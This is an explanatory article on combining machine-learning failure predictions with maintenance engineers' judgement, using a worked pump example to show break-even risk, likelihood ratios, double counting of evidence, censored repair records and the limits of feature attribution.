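# Combining AI failure predictions with expert judgement in maintenance decisions

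## The repair decision and what a failure prediction contributes

Predictive maintenance means timing repairs by a forecast of when a machine will fail, based on data about its condition and use. The forecast usually comes from a statistical or machine-learning model, which is fitted to past records to relate readings such as temperature and vibration to later breakdowns. The decision to repair is mostly made by a maintenance engineer or technician, who sees the forecast and also knows things about the machine that aren't in the data. Combining the forecast with the engineer's judgement takes some care, because that judgement rests partly on evidence already used in the forecast.

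When a bearing in a factory pump shows some wear, the engineer can repair it now, inspect it, or keep the pump running. Repairing it now requires parts, labour and a stoppage, and wastes whatever life the old bearing had left. Keeping the pump running avoids this for now but risks a breakdown, which usually costs more than a planned repair. *Maintenance Approaches*, a guide from the US government laboratory PNNL, gives three reasons: a machine that has run until it broke tends to need more extensive repair, it can damage other equipment when it fails, and it may well fail outside working hours, when the crew earns overtime. An inspection costs less than a repair and doesn't fix the bearing, but it may give the engineer enough information to choose between repairing it and keeping the pump running.

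### Types of maintenance

Run-to-failure (or reactive) maintenance happens after a machine breaks down. Scheduled (or preventive) maintenance follows the calendar or running hours, whatever the machine's condition, while predictive maintenance is based on data about that condition. *Research Suggests Significant Benefits to Investing in Advanced Machinery Maintenance*, from the US standards institute NIST, illustrates the difference with car oil. Some drivers change it every 3 months or 3,000 miles, while newer cars track several variables and indicate when it needs changing. According to PNNL, oil analysis might let a driver go 10,000 miles between changes, but it may cost too much to be worthwhile for one car. It makes more sense for a large compressor that holds gallons of oil. Whether prediction is worthwhile therefore depends on the machine, and run-to-failure can be sensible for a cheap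 one that nobody depends on.

NIST's *Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance* estimates from a survey of US manufacturers that 45.7% of machinery maintenance was reactive, meaning it was done after a breakdown, and that preventable maintenance problems cost $119.1 billion in 2016, mostly in lost sales. The quarter of plants that relied most on reactive maintenance had 3.3 times the downtime of the quarter that relied on it least. This is a correlation, and badly run plants may have both more breakdowns and less planning, so a plant cannot use the ratio to predict how much downtime it would avoid by relying less on reactive maintenance.

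### What a model can output

The simplest output is an alert. The software scores how far current readings are from normal and issues the alert when the score gets high. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) points out that an anomaly need not be a fault. The pump may just be doing unusual work. The alert doesn't give the probability or date of a failure, so the engineer has to find the cause and judge the urgency.

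A failure probability over a stated period is more useful. For the pump, the model estimates a 20% risk of failure within 30 days. The period matters as much as the percentage, and designers choose it to leave time for a repair. Pashami and colleagues mention a system for the air supply of city buses that uses a three-month period.

Other models estimate remaining useful life, the time left until the machine stops doing its job. A single figure can mislead. Suppose a model estimates that the pump has 42 days left, with the kind of error that *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues, 2023) assumes in its main simulation. The pump then has about a two-in-three chance of lasting between 28 and 63 days, and a 20% chance of failing within 30. The same forecast could therefore be reported as "42 days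 left" or "20% chance of failure within 30 days", but an engineer would probably feel safer about the coming month after reading the first. A survival curve avoids this problem by giving the probability that a machine of this kind will still be running at each future date.

None of these outputs includes costs, spare parts, the production plan or safety consequences. Pashami and colleagues give the example of a wind turbine repair, which needs the part in stock, transport to the site, a free crew and suitable weather. They doubt that anyone can formalise all of that well enough to automate the decision. The delivery time for a part can also change which forecast the engineer needs. If a new bearing takes six weeks to arrive, a 30-day risk covers too short a period to decide whether to order one. Kamariotis and colleagues base the order on the risk over the delivery time plus the interval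 to the next decision. For the pump with 42 days left, the risk over the six-week delivery time alone is 50%.

Safety is harder to include in the same calculation. If a breakdown could injure someone, an engineer may reasonably refuse to run the machine even when the financial costs alone would justify the risk.

### The break-even risk

For the pump, a planned repair costs 3,000. A failure costs 10,000 in all, including the repair that follows it. Write *p* for the probability of failure within the period, *R* for the cost of the planned repair and *F* for the cost of a failure. Repairing costs *R* for certain. Waiting costs *F* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which is *p* × *F* on average. Repair is therefore the cheaper choice when

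*p* × *F* > *R*, or equivalently *p* > *R* / *F*.

The ratio *R* / *F* is the break-even risk, the failure probability above which repairing now costs less on average than waiting. For the pump it is 3,000 / 10,000, or 30%. The model's 20% is below that, so it does not justify a repair by itself. Repairing a hundred such pumps would cost 300,000, while leaving them alone would lead to about twenty failures and cost about 200,000.

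The engineer uses knowledge of the plant to estimate *R* and *F*. If a breakdown this month would also hold up an urgent order and cost 20,000, the break-even risk drops to 15%, and the same 20% forecast now favours repair. *Branching out* (2026), which covers machines with several components, splits the planned repair cost into a fixed part and a part for each component. If 1,000 of the pump's 3,000 pays for a stoppage that another job requires anyway, the repair adds only 2,000. With the original breakdown cost, the break-even risk is then 20%, the same as the model's forecast.

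All of this assumes that a repair prevents the failure, which it may not. Opening up a machine can introduce faults. Bernardo's *Cognitive and Functional Frameworks for Hard/Soft Fusion* cites an estimate that maintenance-induced problems cause almost 15% of commercial aviation accidents. If a freshly repaired pump still had a 5% chance of failing within the 30 days, repairing would cost 3,500 on average instead of 3,000, and the break-even risk would rise to 35%.

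The formula also assumes that waiting has no further value, and that nothing after the 30 days counts. That fits the pump if the plant is going to overhaul it at a shutdown in 30 days whatever happens, so suppose that it is. Without the shutdown, a pump that survives the month still has its worn bearing, and the engineer has only put off the bill. Koutas and Straub (2025), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, therefore compare replacing a part now with replacing it at the next opportunity. Leaving out a small correction for when in the period the failure comes, their rule is to replace now if

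*u* < *p* × (*F* − *R*),

where *u* is what the machine's upkeep costs per period in the long run. If a 3,000 repair lasts 30 months, *u* is 100 a month. Putting the repair off saves that 100 and runs a 20% risk of paying 7,000 extra, which is 1,400 on average. The engineer should plainly repair today, and would have to do so at any risk above about 1.4%. A shutdown in the calendar, which no sensor on the pump records, makes the difference between 1.4% and 30%.

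Simulations show a similar but weaker pattern. Kamariotis and colleagues applied the simple rule to 2,000 simulated components with a mean life of 225 cycles and a decision every 10 cycles, and searched for the threshold with the lowest long-run cost. This threshold was below *R* / *F* at every cost ratio they tried. With it, the simple rule also beat their more elaborate policies, but they warn that real plants seldom have enough run-to-failure records to tune the threshold well.

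A very low threshold also raises costs. *Two-stage monitoring design and budgeted condition-based maintenance for LED lighting systems* (2026) simulates lighting maintenance and reports replacement and downtime costs of about 513 with a threshold of 0.1%, compared with 478 with the best representative threshold, 13%. Nearly all of the 513 is for lamps replaced too early.

Waiting can have benefits as well as costs, because the engineer may learn more about the pump's condition. An inspection can provide that information immediately, for a price. If an inspection reliably identified the pumps that would fail within the month, the engineer would repair only those, at an average cost of 20% of 3,000, or 600 per pump, compared with 2,000 for leaving them all alone. The inspection would therefore be worth up to 1,400 per pump. Real inspections are worth less because they miss faults and raise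 false alarms, but they can easily be worthwhile even when the predicted risk of failure is too low to justify a repair.

### Prediction and recommendation

A prediction gives a machine's risk of failure, such as a 20% chance that a pump will fail within 30 days. A recommendation about what to do also depends on costs and constraints. When software displays "keep running", somebody has already chosen values for *R* and *F*, or has set a threshold without thinking about them. An engineer who disagrees with the recommendation should find out whether the predicted risk is wrong or the costs are out of date.

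Organisations can predict failures without using the predictions to decide on repairs. GAO's *Military Readiness*, a December 2022 report from the audit office of the US Congress, found that the military services had begun to pilot predictive maintenance, under a policy dating from 2002, but did not regularly replace parts based on its forecasts. Some newer software tries to link predictions to action. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn work orders, sensor data and engineering knowledge of failures into explanations and suggested actions, under human oversight. Its developers started from the problem that alerts and forecasts leave open what action to take. "Prescriptive maintenance" goes further and has an algorithm plan the work. Pashami and colleagues note that somebody must decide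 which factors the algorithm includes and how to balance them, and that expert knowledge remains essential.

Rijsdijk, van de Wijnckel and Tinga (2024), in *A maturity framework for data driven maintenance*, stress that a decision depends on what an action would cause, whereas a model trained on past measurements only captures what tends to occur together. Better cost figures do not solve this problem. Suppose that pumps with frequent oil top-ups fail more often because leaking pumps need more top-ups. The number of top-ups is then a good predictor of failure, but an engineer who stopped topping up to lower the risk would ruin the pump.

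### What the engineer can add

An input, or feature, is a piece of data that a model uses to compute its prediction. Suppose the pump's model uses oil temperature, vibration and running hours. Shared information is evidence that both the engineer's judgement and the model's prediction already reflect. If the engineer has noticed that the oil runs hot, that is shared information, and raising the 20% because of it would count the heat twice. Private information is anything the engineer knows that helps predict the outcome but that the model does not take into account. An example is a grinding noise at last night's start-up that an operator mentioned to the engineer but nobody recorded.

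Only some of what the engineer alone knows is private information in this sense. A plan to run the pump at double load next week counts, as the noise does, because it affects whether the pump will fail. A penalty clause in a delivery contract raises the cost of a failure without changing its probability. The higher cost already lowers the break-even risk, so an engineer who also raised the probability because of the clause would be counting it twice.

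A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often failures occur. For example, about 20% of the pumps it gives a 20% risk should fail within the 30 days. If 35% of them failed, the pump would be past its break-even risk even though the screen showed 20%. The engineer's judgement still matters when the model is well calibrated, because the 20% describes the whole group of pumps given that figure, and the few that made a grinding noise may fail far more often than the rest.

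An override is an expert decision that goes against what the model's output implies. If the model predicts a 20% risk of failure and the break-even risk is 30%, the output implies keeping the pump running, so an engineer who repairs it because of the noise has overridden the model. The override is sensible if the noise, properly weighed, raises the risk above 30%.

Engineers who work with sensor data call combining such sources "fusion". Bernardo, writing about aircraft, defines hard/soft information fusion as the integration of information from electronic sensors ("hard") with information from people ("soft"). For the pump, this means combining the model's 20% and the engineer's private information into one estimate of the failure risk, then comparing that estimate with the break-even risk. Some fusion happens earlier, inside the software. Bernardo describes railway research in which Galar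 and colleagues mined maintainers' written notes for context and reported more accurate assessments of the equipment. Including notes in the model also leaves the engineer with less to add. Once the grinding noise is an input to the model, it is shared information, and a technician who doesn't know about the change will keep adjusting for it.

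## Counting evidence twice, or not at all

When an engineer notices something worrying about the pump, how far to raise the model's 20% estimate of failure risk depends on what information that estimate already reflects. Equally worrying observations of the same kind can justify raising it to 50%, to 27% or not at all. With a break-even risk of 30%, only the first increase would justify a repair.

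### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. A 20% risk is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, which means one failing pump for every four that keep running. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, so odds of 0.25 become 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. The break-even risk of 30% is odds of about 0.43.

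A likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of an observation if the machine is about to fail, divided by its probability if the machine is not. If 40% of pumps that are about to fail have metal flakes in their oil, and 10% of the others do, then finding flakes has a likelihood ratio of 4. A ratio above 1 raises the estimated risk of failure, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

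Bayes' rule says that the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. When the old odds come from a model, the ratio has to allow for what went into the model. Nieboer, Vergouwe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving prediction models with new markers*, set out this version of the rule for medical risk models, and it carries over to pumps:

new odds = model's odds × likelihood ratio of the observation, *given the model's inputs*.

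The qualification at the end means that the engineer should consider only pumps with the same oil temperature, vibration and running hours, and estimate how much more often the observation occurs in those about to fail than in the others. An observation with a ratio of 4 among pumps in general can have a ratio of 1 among pumps with identical readings.

### Evidence already in the prediction

Suppose the engineer notices that the oil is running hot. She knows that hot oil is four times as common in pumps that are about to fail as in other pumps, so she multiplies the odds of 0.25 by 4 and gets odds of 1. The risk of failure now seems to be 50%, so she repairs the pump.

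But oil temperature is one of the model's inputs. If the heat has a likelihood ratio of 4 in the model too, then the other readings alone put the odds at about 0.06, a risk of 6%, and the heat has already raised that to 20%. The engineer has multiplied the odds by the same 4 again. Pumps with the same oil temperature are all equally hot, so once the model has used the temperature, noticing the heat has a ratio of 1 and the risk is still 20%. She has spent 3,000 on a repair when waiting would have cost 2,000 on average.

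This assumes that the model weights temperature correctly. It may not, for example because the records used to fit it included few hot pumps. If hot pumps with a 20% prediction have failed more often than cool pumps with the same prediction, the engineer has a reason to go above 20% for hot ones. The size of the correction should come from the same comparison, and it will usually be much smaller than a factor of 4.

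### Evidence missing from the prediction

Now suppose she finds metal flakes in the oil. None of the model's inputs reflects them, and the ratio is still 4 among pumps with the same readings. The odds become 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the risk really is 50%. Waiting would cost 5,000 on average, so she should repair. An engineer who trusted the model and left the figure at 20% would wait and lose 2,000 on average, twice what the double counting cost.

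Counting pumps gives the same answer. Of a hundred pumps with a 20% prediction, twenty will fail and eighty won't. Eight of the twenty have flakes, and so do eight of the eighty, so half of the sixteen pumps with flakes will fail.

The general ratio of 4 applies in full only if, among pumps that are about to fail, flakes are equally common whatever the readings, and the same is true among pumps that are not. Statisticians call this conditional independence. *A modular approach to integrating multiple data sources into real-time clinical prediction*, which multiplies ratios from several sources to predict the cause of children's diarrhoea, includes a test of this condition. The condition allows flakes and vibration to go together across the whole fleet, as they will simply because failing pumps tend to have both. It fails if they still go together among the failing pumps alone, or among the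 healthy ones alone.

An engineer can also count her own evidence twice. Suppose she also hears a grinding noise, again with a ratio of 4. Multiplying by both ratios gives odds of 4 and a risk of 80%. But if the same bearing damage nearly always causes both signs together, the noise adds little once she has seen the flakes. *Honey authenticity*, a paper that proposes forensic-style reporting for honey tests, describes a cautious rule of including only one of any strongly correlated results. For the pump, that keeps the risk at 50%.

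### Partial overlap and correlated inputs

Most observations fall between the hot oil and the flakes. Suppose the engineer puts a hand near the bearing housing and finds it unusually hot. The model has no sensor there, but it does use the oil temperature, and a hot housing usually comes with hot oil. The observation is therefore only partly new, which a list of the model's inputs would not show. In general, a hot housing has a ratio of 4. Among pumps with the same readings, perhaps 60% of those about to fail have a hot housing and 40% of the others do, a ratio of only 1.5. The odds become 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a risk of 27%, and the engineer should wait. With a ratio of 4, she would have calculated a risk of 50% and repaired the pump.

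The housing temperature is therefore largely in the prediction already, although nobody listed it as an input. This is probably common because the parts of a machine heat up, speed up and wear together. *Data-driven online monitoring of wind turbines* (2017) models the temperature of a turbine's generator from the outside temperature, the generator's speed and the temperatures of the bearings and gearbox. If a failure model used those four readings, an engineer who looked at the generator's thermometer would mostly see what they already implied. The new information is the difference between the thermometer's reading and the temperature she would expect from the other readings. The turbine study also found no clear temperature above which a generator is in trouble, so the raw reading is hard to interpret anyway.

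Age can get into a prediction the same way. Srinivasan, Andresen and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics*, note that in many benchmark datasets the sensor signals drift steadily over a machine's life and so act as indirect measures of wear. An engineer who raises the risk estimate "because it's an old machine" may be counting part of its age twice, even if the model has no input for age.

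In the simulations of medical risk models in *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, a new risk factor improved a model most when it was uncorrelated with the existing predictor, and the gain tended to shrink as the correlation rose. The gain was also small when the model was already accurate. By that logic, an engineer with a good temperature-based model should spend more time checking for things like flakes and noises, and less time feeling parts for warmth.

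Knowing the inputs can even turn a neutral fact into reassuring evidence. Suppose someone has left a portable heater running next to the pump. The heater is unrelated to the state of the bearing, so its ratio among pumps in general would be about 1. Among pumps with hot oil, though, a heater is a harmless explanation for the heat, so it will be more common next to those that survive than next to those that fail. If its ratio among hot pumps is 0.5, the risk falls from 20% to 11%.

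### A part replaced yesterday

The engineer may know that a colleague replaced the worn bearing yesterday, while the model's data stop the day before. If the replacement has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, it lowers the odds of failure from 0.25 to 0.025, and the risk from 20% to about 2%. This doesn't change her decision, because she would have left the pump alone at 20%. If the model had predicted 40%, however, she would have repaired the pump without this information, and the same ratio would lower the risk to 6%, making the repair unnecessary.

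*Dependability of Sensor Networks for Industrial Prognostics and Health Management* (2017) criticises the practice of building prognostic models to schedule maintenance and then leaving completed maintenance out of them. It also describes a related fault in the training records. Many plants replace machines before they fail, and the replacement date ends up in the data as a failure date. A model fitted to such records will tend to underestimate how long machines last.

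A ratio of 0.1 is hard to judge directly, so the engineer may do better to start from the failure risk of a freshly repaired pump. If 5% of those pumps fail within 30 days, she can use 5%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.2. She should also ask how much of the original 20% came from the bearing, since a new bearing won't fix a leaking seal. Once the model has the new readings and the repair date, she has to stop correcting for the replacement.

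### A faulty sensor

Suppose instead that the engineer knows the oil temperature sensor is broken. The engineer can't treat this as one more observation and multiply the odds by a fixed ratio, because the right ratio depends on the oil's actual temperature, which is unknown. The model's 20% is the risk for a pump whose oil is at the temperature on the screen, say 65 °C. If the oil is really at 80 °C, the model might give 45%, and the engineer should repair the pump. If it is at 55 °C, the model might give 10%.

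The remedy is to recompute the prediction. With a hand-held thermometer, she can take a true reading and have somebody enter it. Without one, she can run the model on the range of temperatures she considers plausible. If the prediction stays below 30% throughout, the fault doesn't affect the decision. If it crosses 30%, she needs the thermometer.

When the software won't accept a corrected reading, she has to set the prediction aside and start from the general failure rate of such pumps. Suppose that 10% of them fail in any 30 days, which is odds of 0.11. If she checks by hand and finds that the oil is hot, she should multiply those odds by the full ratio of 4, which raises the risk to 31%. This was double counting earlier, but it is correct here because the general rate doesn't already account for the heat in her pump. She then has to weigh the vibration and the running hours herself, allowing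 for any overlap between them and the heat.

Faults of this kind can be hard to detect. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) simulated a temperature sensor in an air-conditioning system that drifted by 2.5 °C over two days. A standard statistical check flagged only 111 of the 1,032 faulty samples (11%), because a slow drift starts small. A refined version of the check caught the drift on the first day. The 11% comes from one simulated fault in one system, so it is weak evidence about pumps, but the result does show that a bad input can feed a prediction for some time without triggering an alarm. *Dependability of Sensor Networks* describes sensor reliability as a usual but unrealistic assumption of such models.

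*Accurate Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that noisy sensors can make a forecast too uncertain to help with planning. But if the model is well calibrated and learned from equally noisy readings, its 20% forecast already allows for ordinary sensor noise. An engineer who discounted the forecast because "these sensors are never exact" would also be counting the noise twice.

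### When the engineer and the model agree

Suppose the engineer makes her own estimate before looking at the screen and also gets 20%. People tend to find this agreement reassuring, but whether it should change anything depends on what she based her estimate on.

If she worked from the same temperature, vibration and running hours as the model, she has repeated its calculation and the risk is still 20%. Her agreement may help to rule out a software error, but it adds no evidence about the bearing.

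If she reached her 20% estimate from entirely separate evidence, the combined risk is well above 20%. With a general failure rate of 10%, the model's evidence raises the odds of failure from 0.11 to 0.25, a ratio of 2.25, and her evidence does the same. Applying both ratios gives odds of 0.11 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 0.56, or a risk of 36%, which is high enough to justify a repair that neither estimate would justify alone.

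The general failure rate enters this calculation only once, although both estimates start from it. Srinivasan and colleagues make the same correction when they combine a wear-based forecast with a sensor-based one. They multiply the two forecasts and divide by the baseline forecast, which both already include.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out what happens between these extremes. They write λ for the share of the model's evidence that the person already has. For a person and a model that are equally good on their own, each likelihood ratio should be raised to the power 1 / (1 + λ). With no overlap the power is 1 and both ratios count in full. With complete overlap it is ½, and the two halves add up to one ratio. At half overlap the power is ⅔, which gives the pump a risk of about 25%:

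| Share of the model's evidence that the engineer already has | Combined risk when both estimate 20% |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 25% |
| All | 20% |

By this formula, the agreement raises the pump's estimated risk above the break-even level only if the overlap is less than about a fifth. The formula assumes, for simplicity, that evidence comes in separate pieces with normally distributed errors, and an engineer can't measure λ for a pump with any precision. It still shows how fast the value of agreement falls as the overlap grows. Naive advice weighting, which averages one's own estimate with the model's at the same weights in every case, gives 20% in all three rows.

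Treating overlapping evidence as if it were separate is called correlation neglect, and Kong and colleagues cite earlier experiments that documented it. The size of the resulting error depends heavily on how much the evidence overlaps. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which the risk of a rare disease is 6.5% after one positive result and 83.1% after two independent ones, while a second reading of the same X-ray adds almost no information.

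Adding more opinions doesn't solve the problem. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the limit on this smaller number is often very low. For example, if equally accurate sources have errors with a correlation of 0.5, even a very large number of them is worth no more than two independent sources. Five dashboards that all read one vibration sensor are worse still, because an error in the sensor affects all five.

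### Estimating a likelihood ratio in practice

The examples so far have supplied the ratios, but in practice an engineer has to estimate them. The best source is a record of past pumps that includes predictions, observations and outcomes. She takes the pumps that the model put at about 20% and compares how often flakes turned up among those that failed and among those that didn't. Grouping the pumps by prediction accounts for most of the overlap between the prediction and the flakes, because every pump in the group starts from the same model figure.

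Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, used this kind of comparison to test whether emergency-room doctors add anything to a risk score for patients with internal bleeding. For most values of the score, the doctors' admission decisions still predicted which of the patients with that score would come to harm. The doctors evidently had information that the score did not convey. Alur and colleagues also tried the stricter comparison, between patients with identical values on all nine of the score's inputs. That split 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most of them only a handful of people and too small to say much about individually. A plant with a few dozen pumps would have the same problem much sooner.

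Even the coarser comparison gives an imprecise ratio. Among the hundred pumps from before, flakes appeared in eight of the twenty that failed and eight of the eighty that didn't. The ratio is 4, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to about 9, which corresponds to a failure risk between 30% and 70%. With a quarter as many pumps in the same proportions, the interval runs from 0.7 to 22. This includes 1, so the flakes might be unrelated to failure.

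Likelihood ratios estimated from small samples also tend to be too extreme. Nieboer and colleagues added a new marker to a prostate cancer calculator, using data from one medical site at a time, and tested the result on patients from four others. Updating with likelihood ratios made the calculator better at telling patients with cancer from those without. But its predicted risks became too extreme, with an average calibration slope of 0.61, where 1 would be ideal. The original calculator's slope was already only 0.77, so the ratios caused only part of the problem. A simpler way of estimating them, with fewer quantities to fit, raised the slope to 0.74. If an engineer's ratio of 4 were inflated as much as a slope of 0.61 implies, the true ratio would be about 2.3 and the pump's risk would be 37%.

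Another gap in maintenance records is that when a technician finds flakes and repairs the pump, nobody learns whether it would have failed. If technicians always do this, the records contain no pumps that were left running with flakes, so they can't provide an estimate of the ratio. Counting those repairs as failures would make the ratio too high, and counting them as survivals would make it too low. Notes on what the technician found inside the pump can help, if they exist.

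Without usable records, the engineer has to rely on judgement, and it helps to ask for the two frequencies separately. Of ten pumps with readings like these that failed within a month, how many would have had flakes? Of ten with similar readings that kept running, how many would have had them? The second question is easier to forget, but a sign found in every failing pump is useless if every healthy pump has it too.

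She seldom needs an exact answer. A ratio of about 1.7 is enough to raise the odds from 0.25 to the break-even odds of 0.43. If her plausible range for the flakes is 2.5 to 6, the risk is between 38% and 60%, and she should repair in either case. For the hot housing, a range of 1 to 2.5 puts the risk between 20% and 38%. Because that range includes the break-even risk of 30%, an inspection may well be worth its price.

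## Establishing what the model has taken into account

Before the engineer adjusts the pump's 20% failure prediction, she needs a reliable record of what went into it. An input statement is a short document for users that lists what a maintenance model uses, what it omits and how recent its data are. The model's developer can write most of it, but the plant's staff have to add what is missing from the data.

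A supplier's assurance that "the model considers vibration" is too vague. Suppose the engineer's portable meter shows a sharp vibration peak at the frequency that a damaged bearing produces. If the model uses the full frequency spectrum, its 20% estimate already reflects the peak. If it uses only the daily average, which a small peak barely changes, the peak is almost entirely new information. A third possibility is that the pump's vibration sensor failed last week and the software has used the fleet average since. The supplier could give the same assurance in all three cases, but the engineer should leave the estimate unchanged only in the first.

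### Questions to ask, in order

1. Does the plant record the quantity at all?
2. Is it an input to the model?
3. Does the fitted model make real use of it?
4. Did the model have a fresh reading for this machine today?
5. Is this machine within the range of the training data?
6. What exactly does the model predict: which failure, over what period, assuming what use?
7. Does the output include costs and consequences?

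Plants record more information than their models use. *Knowledge-based Maintenance Framework for Smart Manufacturing* (Kohl, 2025) reports that predictive maintenance relies mainly on structured data such as sensor readings and neglects technician logs and shift reports, whose text is often of poor quality. If an operator notes a grinding noise in the shift log, the model probably doesn't receive that information. The engineer should ask which inputs the current version uses and what form each one takes, because a daily average and a one-minute maximum contain different information.

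An input can also have almost no influence on the fitted model. This may be because the other inputs already imply it, in which case the engineer has nothing to add. It may also be because the input barely varied in the training records. If nearly all the pumps in those records had run for 10,000 to 12,000 hours, the model couldn't learn how 30,000 hours affect a bearing. An engineer who knows that effect has information the model lacks, even though running hours are on the list of inputs.

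When a reading is missing, software often fills the gap with the last known value or an average. If it used the fleet's average oil temperature for this pump, its prediction doesn't reflect the hot oil, and the engineer should adjust the prediction to account for that. The statement should give the time of the last real reading for each input and explain how the software fills gaps.

The training data may not cover the machine's present condition either. Rijsdijk and colleagues note that plants usually collect measurements without experimental control, so the history may lack some faults and operating conditions. If the training pumps all ran at 1,000 to 1,800 rpm and this one now runs at 2,400, the 20% is an extrapolation. Software can warn about this. *PAC Studio Machine Learning* (2026) describes a physics-analysis program that stores each model's training ranges and uses them for on-screen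 checks. A maintenance system could do the same, but checking each input separately would miss a combination of speed and temperature that never occurred in training.

"Failure" also needs a definition, because if the pump's model predicted only bearing failures, the risk from a leaking seal would come on top of the 20%. A model that doesn't use the production plan as an input in effect assumes that the coming month will resemble the past. A failure probability also doesn't show whether maintenance would help. Vanderschueren, Boute and colleagues point out in *Failure prediction vs. maintenance prescription* that a high predicted risk may trigger a routine service, such as cleaning or an oil top-up, when only a costlier repair could still prevent the failure.

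A failure probability does not include costs, but some software instead shows a "priority" score that may already include the machine's importance. If it does, an engineer who moves a pump up the list because it is critical counts its importance twice.

### How past repairs distort the records

The 20% also depends on how the developer treated pumps that technicians repaired before they failed. Statisticians call the records of such pumps censored. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) describes most maintenance datasets as heavily censored, with few machines that ran to failure.

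Suppose the records contain 100 pumps with worrying readings, 50 of which would have failed within 30 days if left alone. Technicians picked 60 for immediate repair and chose well, so those 60 included 40 of the 50. Of the 40 pumps they left running, 10 failed. The developer's estimate of the risk then depends on what he does with the repaired pumps:

| Treatment of the 60 repaired pumps | Estimated risk within 30 days |
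|---|---|
| Count them as survivors | 10% |
| Leave them out | 25% |
| Count them as failures | 70% |
| (True risk if nobody repairs) | 50% |

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with censored records, uses each pump's history up to the day of its repair. It works well when repairs are scheduled by date. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) studies plants that replace all their machines together. Counting only the observed failures there makes lifetimes look too short, because the longest-lived machines are the most likely to still be running on the replacement date. A standard survival estimate corrects this. In the pump example, though, the same method would still give 25%, because the technicians had picked the worst pumps to repair.

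Selective repair can also bias a model's estimate of the effect of maintenance, as with the oil top-ups on leaking pumps. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) warns of this bias where failure-prone machines have received more maintenance. Vanderschueren, Boute and colleagues (2022) tested how much harm it does in *Optimizing maintenance by learning individual treatment effects*. They took machine details from more than 4,000 real service contracts and simulated the failures, so they knew the true effect of maintenance. An ordinary neural network did well when past maintenance was random and got worse as maintenance became more selective. With maintenance frequencies as in the real contracts, the network's schedules cost 11% more than the ideal ones, compared with 7% for a method that corrects for the selection.

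The difference is modest, but in the simulation the records contained everything that had guided past maintenance. Technicians also act on noises and smells that they never record, so the bias in a real plant may be larger.

The developer should explain in the input statement how he handled preventive repairs. If he counted repaired pumps as survivors, the 20% is the risk for a pump that technicians maintain as usual, and the risk is higher if the engineer leaves the pump alone. To handle these repairs better, the developer needs records like those in *Pricing service maintenance contracts using predictive analytics* (2020), where each line shows whether the event was a failure or preventive maintenance and whether observation stopped early.

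### Where to find the answers

A data dictionary lists the quantities in the plant's database, with their units and sources. It shows whether the plant records a quantity, but not whether any model uses it.

Model cards come closer to showing what a model has taken into account. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish one or two pages with each model on its intended uses, training data and performance in different conditions. Their template mentions inputs only briefly, under the model's general details, and they accept that a developer may be unable to describe the training data. A card also describes a version of a model, so it can't show whether a particular pump's sensor was working on a given morning.

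In an ablation test, the developer removes an input, refits the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. A clear loss is good evidence that the model was using the input. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that removing one of the ten top-ranked inputs often made a credit model worse. Little or no loss is harder to interpret. Removing oil temperature might barely reduce the pump model's accuracy because vibration and running hours largely predict it. The prediction would still account for the heat, so the engineer still shouldn't adjust for it. Ablation also averages over the whole fleet, so an input that matters greatly for a few pumps may seem unimportant.

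The engineer can run a simpler test if the software lets her change a reading. If raising the oil temperature from 65 °C to 80 °C moves the prediction from 20% to 45%, the model is using oil temperature for this pump.

### What feature attribution can and cannot show

Feature attribution divides a single prediction among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory. Leaving running hours aside, suppose the model's average prediction is 10% and its prediction for this pump is 20%. The prediction would be 16% if only the oil temperature were known and 12% if only the vibration were known. If temperature is added first, it contributes 6 points and vibration contributes the other 4. If vibration is added first, it contributes 2 points and temperature contributes 8. SHAP averages each input's contribution over the two orders, which gives 7 points for temperature and 3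 for vibration.

SHAP divides the difference between the average prediction and this one among the model's inputs, so a chart of these contributions can rank the inputs but can't show which facts the model lacked. If the pump made a grinding noise last night and no input recorded it, the chart would be the same as if the pump had run quietly. The chart can still look complete, because the contributions always add up to the whole difference.

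The engineer also can't tell from the size of a contribution how far to adjust the prediction. If the vibration had been normal, its contribution might have been close to zero, but the model would still have used the reading. An engineer who lowered the 20% because "at least it isn't vibrating" would be counting the normal reading twice.

SHAP values are less reliable when inputs are correlated. To predict "with only the temperature known", the software has to replace the vibration reading. It can draw replacements from all pumps or only from pumps with similar oil temperatures, and the choice changes the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that for two perfectly correlated inputs the results of the two methods can differ by an arbitrary factor, so a SHAP value is not well defined until the developer says which method they used.

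Rankings can also change when the developer refits the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In its example, a lending model is refitted on the same data with different random seeds, and the most important input is income in about half the refits and the ratio of debt to income in the other half. This happens because the model can use either of two inputs that contain nearly the same information. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, so the 68% needs confirmation.

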